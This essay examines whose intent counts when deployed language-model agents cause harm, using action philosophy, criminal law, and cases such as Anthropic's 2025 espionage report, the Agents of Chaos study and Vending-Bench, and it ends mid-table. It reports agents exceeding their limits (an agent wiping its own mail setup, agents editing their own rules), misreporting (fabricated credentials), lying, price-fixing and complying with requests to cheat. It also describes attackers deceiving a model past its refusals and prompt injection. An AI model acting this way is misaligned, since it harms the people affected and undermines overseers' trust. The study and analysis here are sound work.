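# Whose intent is it when a deployed language model agent behaves maliciously?

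## What a deployed agent is made of, and what "intent" means

A language model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools, memory and accounts, so that the model's text becomes an email, a shell command or a payment. The *model* is the trained network, and the company that trained it (the *developer*) may supply it to thousands of agents. The *operator* is the person or firm that sets up an agent, gives it instructions and accounts, and lets it run. A *platform* is a service that hosts the agent or on which the agent acts. Agents have harassed people, deceived them and broken into computers, sometimes because a human told them to and sometimes, as far as anyone can tell, without any human wanting it.

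Law and ordinary morality both treat intended harm differently from unintended harm. When an employee sends a threatening letter, investigators can start by questioning the employee. When an agent sends one, it is less clear where to start, because one company trained the model, someone else wrote its standing instructions, and the computer may belong to neither. Whether the intent lies with the model, the instructions, the operator, the platform or nobody depends partly on how people built the agent and partly on what "intent" means.

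### One threatening email, followed backwards

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a furniture shop uses an agent to chase unpaid invoices. At 3 a.m., the agent emails a customer who owes £340 and threatens to tell his employer about the debt unless he pays by Friday. The owner learns of the email when the customer's lawyer calls.

In her last message, four days earlier, she asked the agent to get the overdue total under £2,000 by the end of the month. She controls this layer completely. She knew the target and the deadline, and could have learned from the agent's outbox that its reminders were getting harsher. But nobody started the agent that night. In OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, a timer starts the agent every thirty minutes by default and has it work through a checklist. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes this mechanism. In the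 study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and chat access. Most of what those agents did still began with a human message, and the timers often failed to fire, so in early 2026 an agent could send an unprompted email at three in the morning, but this wasn't typical.

Some of what the agent added to her request came from its memory. OpenClaw stores memory as plain text files, with a running log for each day and a curated file of longer-lasting facts. Suppose the agent wrote in its log two weeks earlier that this customer ignored three reminders, then answered within an hour when the fourth mentioned his employer. No human approved that entry. The owner could have opened the file at any time but probably never did.

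Outsiders can get into this layer too. Shapira and colleagues document a case in which a person with no authority over an agent got it to store a link to a "constitution" that the person could keep editing. Better engineering may not fully fix this, because a model receives instructions and ordinary data as a single stream of tokens (word fragments) and has no reliable way to separate them. If the line about the employer had come from a hostile email, *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) would classify it as an "environment-side failure", in which the operator's account remains responsible for the session but the outsider is the proximate cause.

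The *system prompt* is the standing text that sets out the model's role, goals and limits. In OpenClaw, much of this text sits in a handful of files, which the framework feeds to the model on every turn. One holds operating rules, and another, SOUL.md, covers persona, tone and boundaries. Suppose the shop's persona file contains the sentence "You are relentless and never accept a first no." The owner may have written it or left it in from a template, or the agent may have added it after a good week, since OpenClaw agents can edit all of these files, including their own operating rules. One file can therefore have several authors, and only an edit history can distinguish them. Shapira and colleagues could chart the edits to one agent's files, but an owner who keeps no old versions has no way to tell who wrote the sentence.

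The model's general habits come from the developer, and developers publish what they are aiming for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses the document in training. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, wants its models to obey users and the firms that build on them, outside certain categories of harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a small set of hard rules binds everyone, while users and these firms can override a larger set of defaults. So a good part of what a developer intends is for the model to carry out other people's intentions. Outsiders also find it hard to connect the published text to a particular behaviour. Yuval Shany, in an article on Claude's new constitution, complains that the document gives little context on how Anthropic works it into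 training.

A developer can learn from testing roughly how often its model makes threats when given a collection target. Whether the developer could have known about this shop and this customer depends on where the model runs. A developer that runs the model on its own computers processes the whole email and could screen it. But one of the two models in the *Agents of Chaos* study, Kimi K2.5, has open weights, so anyone can download it and run it where its developer sees nothing.

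The remaining parties are the hosting services, here a cloud company that rents out the virtual machine and an email provider that carries the message. Both can cut the agent off. They don't see the owner's purposes, though the email provider may have complaints from other recipients on file. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a platform operator makes a safety design decision when it lets agents interact without restriction or moderation, and that courts should examine this decision as they would a developer's choice to omit content filters. The argument fits a social network for agents better than an email provider that doesn't know a machine wrote the message.

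Traditional agency law, the law of acting on another's behalf, deals with a user and an agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds the developer as a third actor, because the developer defines what the agent can do at all. The paper also warns that the decision behind a harm gets harder to trace as more actors take part.

Software firms already use the word "intent" for several of these layers, which can cause confusion. *Governing AI Agent Behavior* (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026), a post for Microsoft's security community, distinguishes four kinds of intent and gives them this order of priority when they conflict: organizational (company policy), role-based (the agent's job within the firm), developer (the limits its builder designed in) and user (the user's request). These are purposes and instructions. Ranking them is a sensible way to decide what an agent should refuse, but it doesn't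 help determine whether the owner meant the customer to feel threatened. From here on, *intent* has its narrower sense of acting in order to bring something about.

### Intent in the philosophy of action

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person did not know they were doing that thing. The same action has many true descriptions, and the person may know of it under some and not others. In passages reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is Smith's. His single action is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" and unintentional under "sawing Smith's plank".

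The shop owner's position is similar. She intentionally runs the agent under the description "collecting what customers owe me". The same act is also "having a customer threatened", but she can truthfully say she did not know she was doing that. We can't say whether she intended the act until we specify which description we mean.

Anscombe's best-known example makes the excuse harder to accept. A man pumps drinking water into a house. Someone has poisoned the source to kill the people living there, and has told him so. He is moving his arm, pumping water, replenishing the supply and poisoning the inhabitants, and each of these can be the reason for the one before. Suppose he says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this answer falls outside the range that marks an action as intentional, but then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions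 are just by stating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) judges a version of the case differently, holding that a paid pumper who carries on after learning of the poison does poison the household intentionally, even though he neither intends nor desires the harm. An operator who has seen the threats go out and leaves the agent running because the money is coming in is in much the same position as this pumper. Philosophers disagree about whether to call that intentional, and the law has a separate word for it, discussed later.

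In a 1963 essay, the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the reason a person acts on consists of a "pro-attitude" (wanting, very broadly understood) towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He called this pair of mental states a primary reason and held that it causes the action. The University of Notre Dame's notes on Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" use his example of a man who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. The man turned on the light intentionally, because he wanted to, but he had no such attitude towards alerting anyone. The causal claim matters because people often have several reasons for doing something and act on only one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought that only a causal account could explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it.

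The owner's wish for money, the persona file and the note in memory would each make sense of the threat, but under Davidson's theory an investigator must find out which of them produced it. This is partly an experimental question for an agent, since an engineer can delete the note, run the agent again and see whether the threat disappears. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) takes this approach in a simple grid world, altering an agent's written reasoning or the activations inside the network to test their effect on what it does next. The paper uses "belief" and "preference" only as labels for measured behaviour and internal representations. The pairing of belief and desire is harder to apply to language models than to animals, whose drives we can usually guess and use to work out their beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) observe in *Difficulties with Evaluating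 a Deception Detector for AIs* that a language model's beliefs and desires are often both uncertain, so the same behaviour fits many combinations.

Causation alone is also not enough to make an act intentional, as Davidson recognised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who plans to shake as a signal to a confederate, grows nervous at the thought, and shakes from nerves. The intention caused the shaking, but the person did not shake intentionally. Similarly, the shop owner's desire for payment helped cause the threat, but by a route she neither chose nor foresaw, so it would be a mistake to infer from the desire that she intended the threat.

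The philosopher Michael Bratman thought that Davidson's early account left out intentions about future actions. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment, which is more than the strongest desire of the moment. People who intend to do something tend to stick with it without reconsidering, work out how to do it, and avoid forming intentions that conflict with it. Their plans are partial, and they fill in the details as circumstances change. Computer scientists took up the idea early, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces "belief-desire-intention" software agents back to Bratman's 1987 book.

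For a deployed agent, this suggests looking for a goal that persists from one session to the next and steers later choices. An OpenClaw agent can store such a goal by writing the steps of a plan into the checklist that the timer brings up. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents hardly ever did this and kept asking humans for detailed instructions instead. They acknowledge that scheduler bugs may partly explain this, and newer models may well behave differently. A log of one threatening email is weak evidence of a Bratman-style intention. A checklist item that lasts three weeks and shapes forty emails is much better evidence, though someone would still have to establish who put it there.

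Bratman's point about partial plans also applies to the operator. "Get the overdue total under £2,000" is a partial plan, and the agent filled in the means. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs), would have developers build in previews and approvals so that any high-risk step the agent intends to take becomes part of the user's own plan. If the owner had seen a draft of the threat and clicked "approve", she could no longer say that the threat was not part of her plan.

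All of this assumes that something in the agent could have beliefs, desires or plans. *Realists* hold that an intention is an inner state, so an agent has one only if something inside it represents the goal and drives what it does. *Instrumentalists* hold that a system has intentions if treating it as having them is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour, an approach Daniel Dennett named the *intentional stance*. Realism does not by itself rule out intentions in a machine. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that agents which store their observations and desires as English sentences meet even a demanding realist test for belief and desire, while *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the agency people ascribe to them. The experiments on simulated blackmail are the proper test of that dispute.

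Anyone who ascribes an intention to the machine also has to decide which entity has it. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" for language models. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he ties these states to a virtual entity that lasts as long as a particular thread of conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On that view, "the model threatened the customer" is imprecise, because the same model was running thousands of other agents that night and only one had the line about the employer in its memory.

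### Four states of mind in criminal law

Courts have to rule on intent even though philosophers disagree about what it is, and American criminal law gives them a fairly tidy scheme. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, divides culpability into four levels. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wanted legislatures to drop older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. In the Code, "with intent" means only the highest of the four levels.

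| State of mind | Test for a harmful result | The shop owner as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | It is the person's conscious object to cause the result | She tells the agent to frighten late payers by mentioning their employers |
| Knowingly | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | She only wants the money, but has watched the agent threaten every late payer and gives it a new list |
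| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She has seen one threat in the outbox and leaves the agent running unsupervised |
| Negligently | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | She never checks the outbox, although the setup guide warns that agents can escalate |

For the last two rows, the lapse must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. The indifferent man at the pump belongs in the second row. Whether or not he poisoned the household "intentionally" in the philosophers' sense, he did it knowingly, which is enough for many offences. When a statute names no state of mind, purpose, knowledge or recklessness is enough under the Code's default, but negligence is not.

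The Code tests the state of mind separately for each material element of an offence. This is close to Anscombe's point about descriptions, in statutory form: the owner can act purposely as regards sending emails and only negligently as regards their being threats. There is also a rule for people who would rather not find out. If an offence requires knowledge of some fact, awareness of a high probability that the fact exists will do, unless the person actually believes that it does not. An owner who suspects that the agent has been threatening people, and stops its copies of outgoing mail so as not to see them, gains little by it. (Lawyers speak of *wilful blindness*.)

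Under this scheme, none of the four states can belong to the agent itself. The Code's definition of a "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, but does not mention software. A prosecutor using the Code therefore has to go back through the layers and ask what a human or firm wanted, knew or should have noticed.

### Who intended it, who is to blame, who must pay

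People who argue about an agent's misdeeds often treat these three questions as one, but they can have three different answers. If the shop owner never looked at the outbox, then no human intended the threat. She may still be to blame, since negligence requires no intent. And the person who has to pay may deserve no blame at all, as when her insurer covers the damage. Even in criminal law, the *Model Penal Code* allows for offences that require no guilty state of mind. An email provider can close the agent's account because it sends threats, without deciding who intended them or who is to blame. Intent becomes relevant if the provider has to decide whether to let the owner open another account.

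Proposals for regulating agents tend to address one of the questions and leave the others open. *Who Owns This Agent?* first separates harm involving malicious operators from harm involving benign ones, then sorts the benign operators' accidents by whether the agent, the operator's configuration or outside content went wrong. The first step addresses intent and the second helps assign blame, but neither settles who compensates the customer. *Acting with AI* focuses on who pays. It argues that if a system offers the user a meaningful way to review the agent's steps and the user knowingly switches it to autonomous mode, that choice may increase the user's share of the fault. The paper would also require whoever controls the recording equipment to preserve tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls and approvals. Those records would help answer questions of intent, blame and compensation.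 Without them, the owner cannot show that she did not write the sentence about being relentless.

In the *Agents of Chaos* study, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it raised the option of resetting the whole email account. The researcher approved this twice, and Ash wiped its own mail setup. The secret remained in the mailbox on the provider's servers, and the owner, who had not heard of the plan, had to reinstall the mail system by hand. Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and list the researcher, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the framework's developers who allowed unrestricted shell access, and the company that trained the model. They do not choose among them, noting that psychology, philosophy and law would each approach the choice differently.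 Intent is easier to assign than fault, at least if the act is described as resetting the account, because the researcher meant that to happen.

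## A human attacker and an unwitting model: the 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

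The group was the operator, since it set up the agents and told them what to do. Anthropic was both developer and platform, because Claude ran on its service. There is little doubt that the human operators, unlike the shop owner, intended the harm, although the agents carried out most of the operation.

| Stage | Claude agents | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost no part | Chose the organisations |
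| Surveying networks | Nearly all the work, on several targets at once | Little involvement |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Going deeper | Collected credentials and tried them on other systems | Authorised the use of credentials and access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
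| Handing over | Wrote up the operation | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, they spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators lied about the purpose of their requests. The deception worked until the persistence of their activity exposed them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers, the programs that flag possible cyberattacks.

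### How autonomous were the agents?

When the report came out, some security researchers objected, with some reason, that it overstated the agents' autonomy. The 80 to 90 per cent figure covers only tactical work, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it weighed hours of automated scanning against a two-minute decision to attack. It also treats the request rate, which peaked at several operations per second, as proof of autonomy. That speed rules out a person typing every command, but an ordinary script can be just as fast. The report also didn't include technical traces that outsiders could have used to check its account.

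Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Presumably no human wanted the false reports, so even in this case the agents did some things that no human intended.

Exactly how much of the work the agents did matters little for deciding who intended the break-ins, because in any case the operators chose the victims, wanted their data, and approved the moves from scouting to breaking in and then to stealing. They had what Bratman would call a partial plan. The agents filled in the means, and the operators adopted the most important of those means by approving them.

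### Innocent agency, step by step

English criminal law has long had a rule for people who get someone else to do the deed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* illustrates it with *Saunders and Archer*, an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The wife had passed on the poison without knowing about it, and the court convicted the husband of murder. Lawyers call this *innocent agency*, and it works as follows:

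1. Someone carries out the conduct that the offence forbids, such as handing over the poison.
2. That person is not guilty of the offence, because they are under ten, have a defence of insanity, or lack the required state of mind.
3. Someone else deliberately caused them to do it, and did have the required state of mind.
4. The law treats this other person as having committed the offence personally.

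The last step distinguishes the rule from accessory liability. An accessory assists or encourages a crime that another person commits, but the wife committed no crime for her husband to assist. Williams (1992) writes in *Innocent Agency and Causation* that the instigator is not an accessory to the agent's "noncrime". The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended in *Participating in Crime* (2007) replacing the judge-made rule with a statute that would still make the instigator liable as a principal offender.

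In the espionage campaign, the forbidden conduct was entering computers without permission. GTG-1002's operators plainly satisfy step three. Step two is harder to apply because it lists reasons why a *human being* might escape conviction. *Operational Agency* explains that the law treats an AI system as property, so a court would never examine Claude's state of mind.

This gap doesn't help the attackers, who are the principal offenders either way. If Claude is only property, they committed the offence with a tool, as a burglar does with a crowbar, and no special doctrine is needed. If Claude is enough like a person for the doctrine to apply, they committed it through an innocent agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also finds the criminal user's case straightforward, but suggests treating a user who leaves the final act to the AI as an accessory or a conspirator. Accessory liability seems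 a poor fit when no other human commits the offence, and conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, avoid the question of personhood. They argue that courts routinely infer or impute intent to allocate blame, so legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. On their view, an AI system can be a "non-personal" agent whose conduct the law attributes to a human principal. This works well when a human wanted the result. It is more contentious when nobody did, because the law then assigns intent to someone who didn't have it.

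### Was the model innocent?

Glanville Williams's criminal law textbook, quoted in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, compares the innocent agent to a puppet. The comparison fits this case poorly because Claude was trained to refuse certain requests, and the attackers had to lie to it to get past that training.

*Cogan and Leak*, an English case from the 1970s, is closer. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, and led him to believe that she consented. Leak knew that she did not. Cogan understood the act but was mistaken about her consent, and the courts held Leak responsible for the rape. A model that mistakes an intrusion for legitimate work is in a similar position. It processes the technical details correctly but has been falsely told that the network's owner agreed.

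Some evidence counts against this charitable reading. Claude sorted stolen records by their intelligence value, and in one operation it created a hidden account for later access. A human contractor who did this for days without asking questions might well be wilfully blind. Anthropic says the model carried out individual tasks without access to the broader malicious context, but it also describes Claude keeping track of operations over several days. Anthropic published no transcripts that would show how much information any one instance had.

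A prosecutor may not need to establish whether the model knew what it was doing. *11.3 Innocent agency*, part of the Attorney-General's Department's guide to the Australian Criminal Code, explains that the doctrine's name is misleading because the prosecution does not have to prove that the agent was innocent. This rule is sensible for AI systems too. An instigator is no less guilty if a human go-between knew everything, although the go-between can then be charged as well. When the go-between is a model, the instigator is the only one to charge, even if the model "knew".

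The attackers' lie is also evidence against them, because they had a reason to mislead the model only if they expected an honest description of the work to fail. That makes it hard to argue that they thought the work was legitimate.

Whether Claude could have recognised the attack from its inputs matters more to Anthropic. If it could have, better refusal training might help. If the deception would have fooled a careful human, a stricter Claude would also refuse honest security testers who make similar requests, and Anthropic would do better to look for patterns across an account. In this case, sustained activity exposed the group.

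It is much harder to argue that Anthropic itself is criminally liable. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, offences typically require a defendant to act knowingly or wilfully, and liability for assisting a crime generally requires a specific intent to further it. A general-purpose model has so many legitimate uses that supplying one is weak evidence of that intent. Detection changes the position somewhat, because once Anthropic knew what an account was for, it would have been leaving the account open knowingly and would have needed a good reason to do so.

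### When the human share falls to almost nothing

By 2026, many other attackers worked this way. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), given to a US House subcommittee in June, reports that Google had seen a suspected China-linked group use agents against Asian technology firms with little human oversight. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, found that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. One Russian-linked group targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and its operators stepped in mostly to refine the automated workflows. Across the operations in the report, humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

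In November 2026, Google reported a system with even less human involvement, which it named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system studies security updates to work out what flaws they fix, then writes attacks and launches them automatically. Google's analysts believe it ran the first intrusion with no human involved at any stage. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the unattended part more narrowly, as the path from a published fix to a working attack. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets.

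Switzerland has confirmed its first five cyberattacks using AI agents (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure.

Even with exploit_agent, the intent belongs to a human. A Russian comment in its configuration file marks where the person setting it up should enter the access keys, and the stolen data suggests an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Somebody built the system to break into computers and switched it on. A person who rigs a shotgun to a door intends to shoot whoever opens it, even if the person is asleep when the gun goes off and doesn't know who the victim will be.

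People see a machine as more of a cause when it does more of the work. In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants saw the human as the greater cause when the human set both the goal and the means, but attributed more to the AI when it had more agency. They also saw the developer as a major cause, which reduced the user's share but not the AI's. A defence lawyer could exploit both tendencies. But attackers who leave the details to an agent want the data just as much, even if they cause less of the theft.

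The agent's choices can still affect which crimes its user is responsible for. Suppose an agent sent to copy a hospital's files deletes them instead. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would hold the user responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if the user foresaw it as possible, but not for an unrelated crime that the user neither intended nor foresaw. For the rule about foreseen crimes, the paper relies on a 1985 case whose test the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). In English law, foresight is now evidence that an accomplice intended the further crime, but is no longer enough on its own to make the accomplice guilty of it.

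### When the operator is a victim too

The account holder isn't always the attacker. In one case from its 2026 report, Anthropic found that criminals had stolen a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who looked only at the account would have taken the company for the operator. The platform should cut off the key in either case, but banning the company as an offender would punish a victim. (Finding the person behind an account is a larger problem, which comes up again with the social network Moltbook.)

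An outsider can also influence an agent through what it reads, without touching the account. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants text in an email, web page or shared file, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Agents of Chaos* covers such attacks and cruder ones, in which people simply talked to agents that were not theirs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's *owner*, who has administrative control over it, from *non-owners*, who have none. They found that some agents obeyed non-owners and others were vulnerable to someone impersonating the owner.

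The agent Ash wiped its own mail setup to protect a non-owner's secret. As in the espionage campaign, a human supplied the goal, the agent found the means, and the human approved them. But this human had no authority over Ash, and the owner, who did, lost his mail setup.

Innocent agency applies to the outsider much as it did to GTG-1002. If someone tricks another person's agent into committing an offence, the trickster has the guilty state of mind and the agent's owner does not. Planted text complicates this because the owner's own request or timer may set off the harmful act days later. The owner is then like Anscombe's man at the pump, except that he doesn't know about the poison. He intentionally pumps the water, but the person who poisoned the source is the one who intentionally poisons people.

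The owner may still be at fault for leaving the agent exposed. OpenClaw's security guidance warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their setup did not follow it. They also gave the agents unrestricted access to the command line, contrary to the default settings. A business that did the same might be negligent, or reckless if it had read the warning.

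The degree of negligence depends partly on how likely an attack is to succeed. The study was designed to find vulnerabilities rather than measure that likelihood, and a single successful attack is enough to reveal one. Some attempts failed when agents spotted a malicious broadcast, refused to help with a forged email or resisted manipulation.

Owners who intended the harm can easily claim that a stranger planted the instruction. The agent's output can be identical whether or not the claim is true, so an investigator needs the incoming text, its source and its edit history, and has to check whether the owner could have written the text.

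## Asking for profit and getting lies: the die-roll delegation experiments

The espionage group told Claude which organisations to break into, but most operators name only a result and leave the method to the agent, as the furniture-shop owner did when she asked for a lower overdue total. If the agent lies to get that result, the operator can truthfully say that she never asked it to. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on what people do when delegating to a machine gives them that excuse.

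### Ten rolls of a die

Three of their four main studies used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported each one, and earned a US cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but hundreds of studies have used the task, and people's behaviour in it predicts things like fare-dodging on public transport.

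In study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a program in one of three ways. Study 2 had 801 participants and made delegation optional, and about half of those with the option took it. In study 3, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language.

| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Participants | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
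| In person | Entered the ten numbers | 152 in study 1, 205 in study 2 | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose what the program should report for each face of the die | 142 and 104 | About 75% |
| Example data | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program on: accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | 150 and 103 | About 50% |
| High-level goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 and 99 | About 15% |
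| Free language | Wrote one instruction for a human and one for a chatbot | 390 in study 3 | About 75% |

Participants who cheat with explicit rules have to enter something like "if the die shows 1, report 6", whereas with the dial they only have to move a pointer towards profit. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more with the dial because it spares them the discomfort of ordering a lie. But they had not expected so much cheating under explicit rules, so delegating the task seems to make people somewhat less honest even when they have to write the lie out themselves.

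The 15 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the researchers counted every notch except full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and people choosing a notch at random would land on the honest one about 14 per cent of the time. Some participants may have set the dial without much thought. But the dial and the example data also shifted people from partial towards full cheating, so carelessness is less likely to explain the whole effect.

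Studies 1 and 2 are useful for thinking about intent because the machines were simple. The program behind the dial took the real rolls, looked up a target total for the chosen notch, and changed numbers at random until they added up to that total. Hardly anyone would say that this program intended to deceive, and if anyone did intend to, it was the person who set the dial.

### Instructions in ordinary language

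People rarely use a dial to instruct a deployed agent. The instructions in study 3 look more like real prompts, and some only hinted at what the writer wanted. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

The people who wrote the instructions said that about a quarter of them asked for some cheating. That is similar to the rate under explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial, so most people didn't use vague language to cheat even though they could have. They also didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

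Humans and machines differed more in how often they obeyed instructions to cheat. The researchers recruited another 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them five cents for each report that matched what the instructions' writer wanted. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4 and later tested three other models. Humans and machines nearly always followed honest instructions. When asked to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. Many humans gave up the money and reported honestly.

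Study 4 repeated this with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating. These models are well out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The results do show that an operator can't assume a model will refuse a request that an employee would refuse.

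### What the person at the dial intended

A participant who chooses "maximize profit" wants money and may not want to deceive anyone. *Direct intent*, roughly what the Model Penal Code calls acting purposely, covers the means as well as the end. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on Bratman and a criminal law textbook to treat every intermediate step necessary for an intended outcome as intended too.

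In the die-roll task, false reports are the only way to earn more than the rolls are worth. Someone who sets the dial before seeing any rolls has only about a one in 60 million chance that all ten will be sixes. So a participant who understands the dial and turns it all the way to profit directly intends the false reports as a means to the money, even if they never used the word "lie".

*Oblique intent* covers results that a person neither wants nor needs but foresees as virtually certain. The textbook example is a man who blows up an aircraft to claim the insurance on its cargo. He would be glad if the crew survived, but he knows they won't. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords held that a jury may find intent to kill or seriously injure if that result was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. Under the Model Penal Code, the man kills the crew knowingly. *Extending counterfactual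 accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) explains that without this category, people could pass off unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects.

In the tax task, for example, someone who sets out to declare no income isn't trying to hurt the Red Cross, but the charity is certain to lose the money. A prosecutor who relies on oblique intent also has less to prove about motive. Ashton notes that in some cases it is enough to know that the person was pursuing some intended result, without knowing which one.

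The example data fits *recklessness* better. Participants saw ten rolls but only five of the reports that went with them, so someone who picked the "sometimes inflated" set knew the program might cheat but couldn't tell how often. The same goes for a participant who doesn't quite understand the dial but suspects that it will produce false reports and turns it anyway. (Whether recklessness is enough depends on the offence, which will matter for hacking law in the Hugging Face case.)

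*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) raises the doctrine of *wilful blindness* and asks whether to examine the human's or the model's mental state when someone hands a controversial decision to an AI. For the dial, it can only be the human's. But the doctrine fits the dial poorly because it concerns facts that already exist, and the program hasn't reported anything when the participant sets the dial. The US Supreme Court, in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), also required a deliberate step to avoid learning the fact. A participant may like the dial because it spares them from typing "report 6". This is easy to confuse with wilful blindness, but they know just as much about what will happen as if they had typed it. The doctrine is more useful once the agent is running and there are emails the operator can avoid reading.

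All this depends on participants understanding what the dial would do. They read an explanation and watched an animation, and the label "maximize accuracy" at the other end was a strong hint that pursuing profit would reduce accuracy. But the experiment recorded their choices and didn't establish what each of them believed, so it doesn't show that 85 per cent of them intended to deceive.

### A vending machine business

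The die-roll task is unusual because there is no honest way to earn more. An agent told to make money for a business doesn't have to lie, because it can negotiate harder or stock better products. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, has studied what models do when they have honest options.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds wholesalers, negotiates by email and handles customers' refund demands, and some suppliers try to exploit it. The system prompt makes profit the primary goal and tells the model it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reported a further instruction to "do whatever it takes". In an Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

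Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in early 2026 with an average final balance of about $8,017. According to the business magazine Inc., it offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then reconsidered and kept the money. It also lied to suppliers about exclusivity, and Futurism reported that it formed a price-fixing cartel with its competitors.

Newer models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model still fixed prices, though less often, and found none of its predecessors' lying. A month later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial relapse. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was illegal and unethical "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it anyway because it could pass as "market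 stabilization".

By September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* had compared five recent models. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
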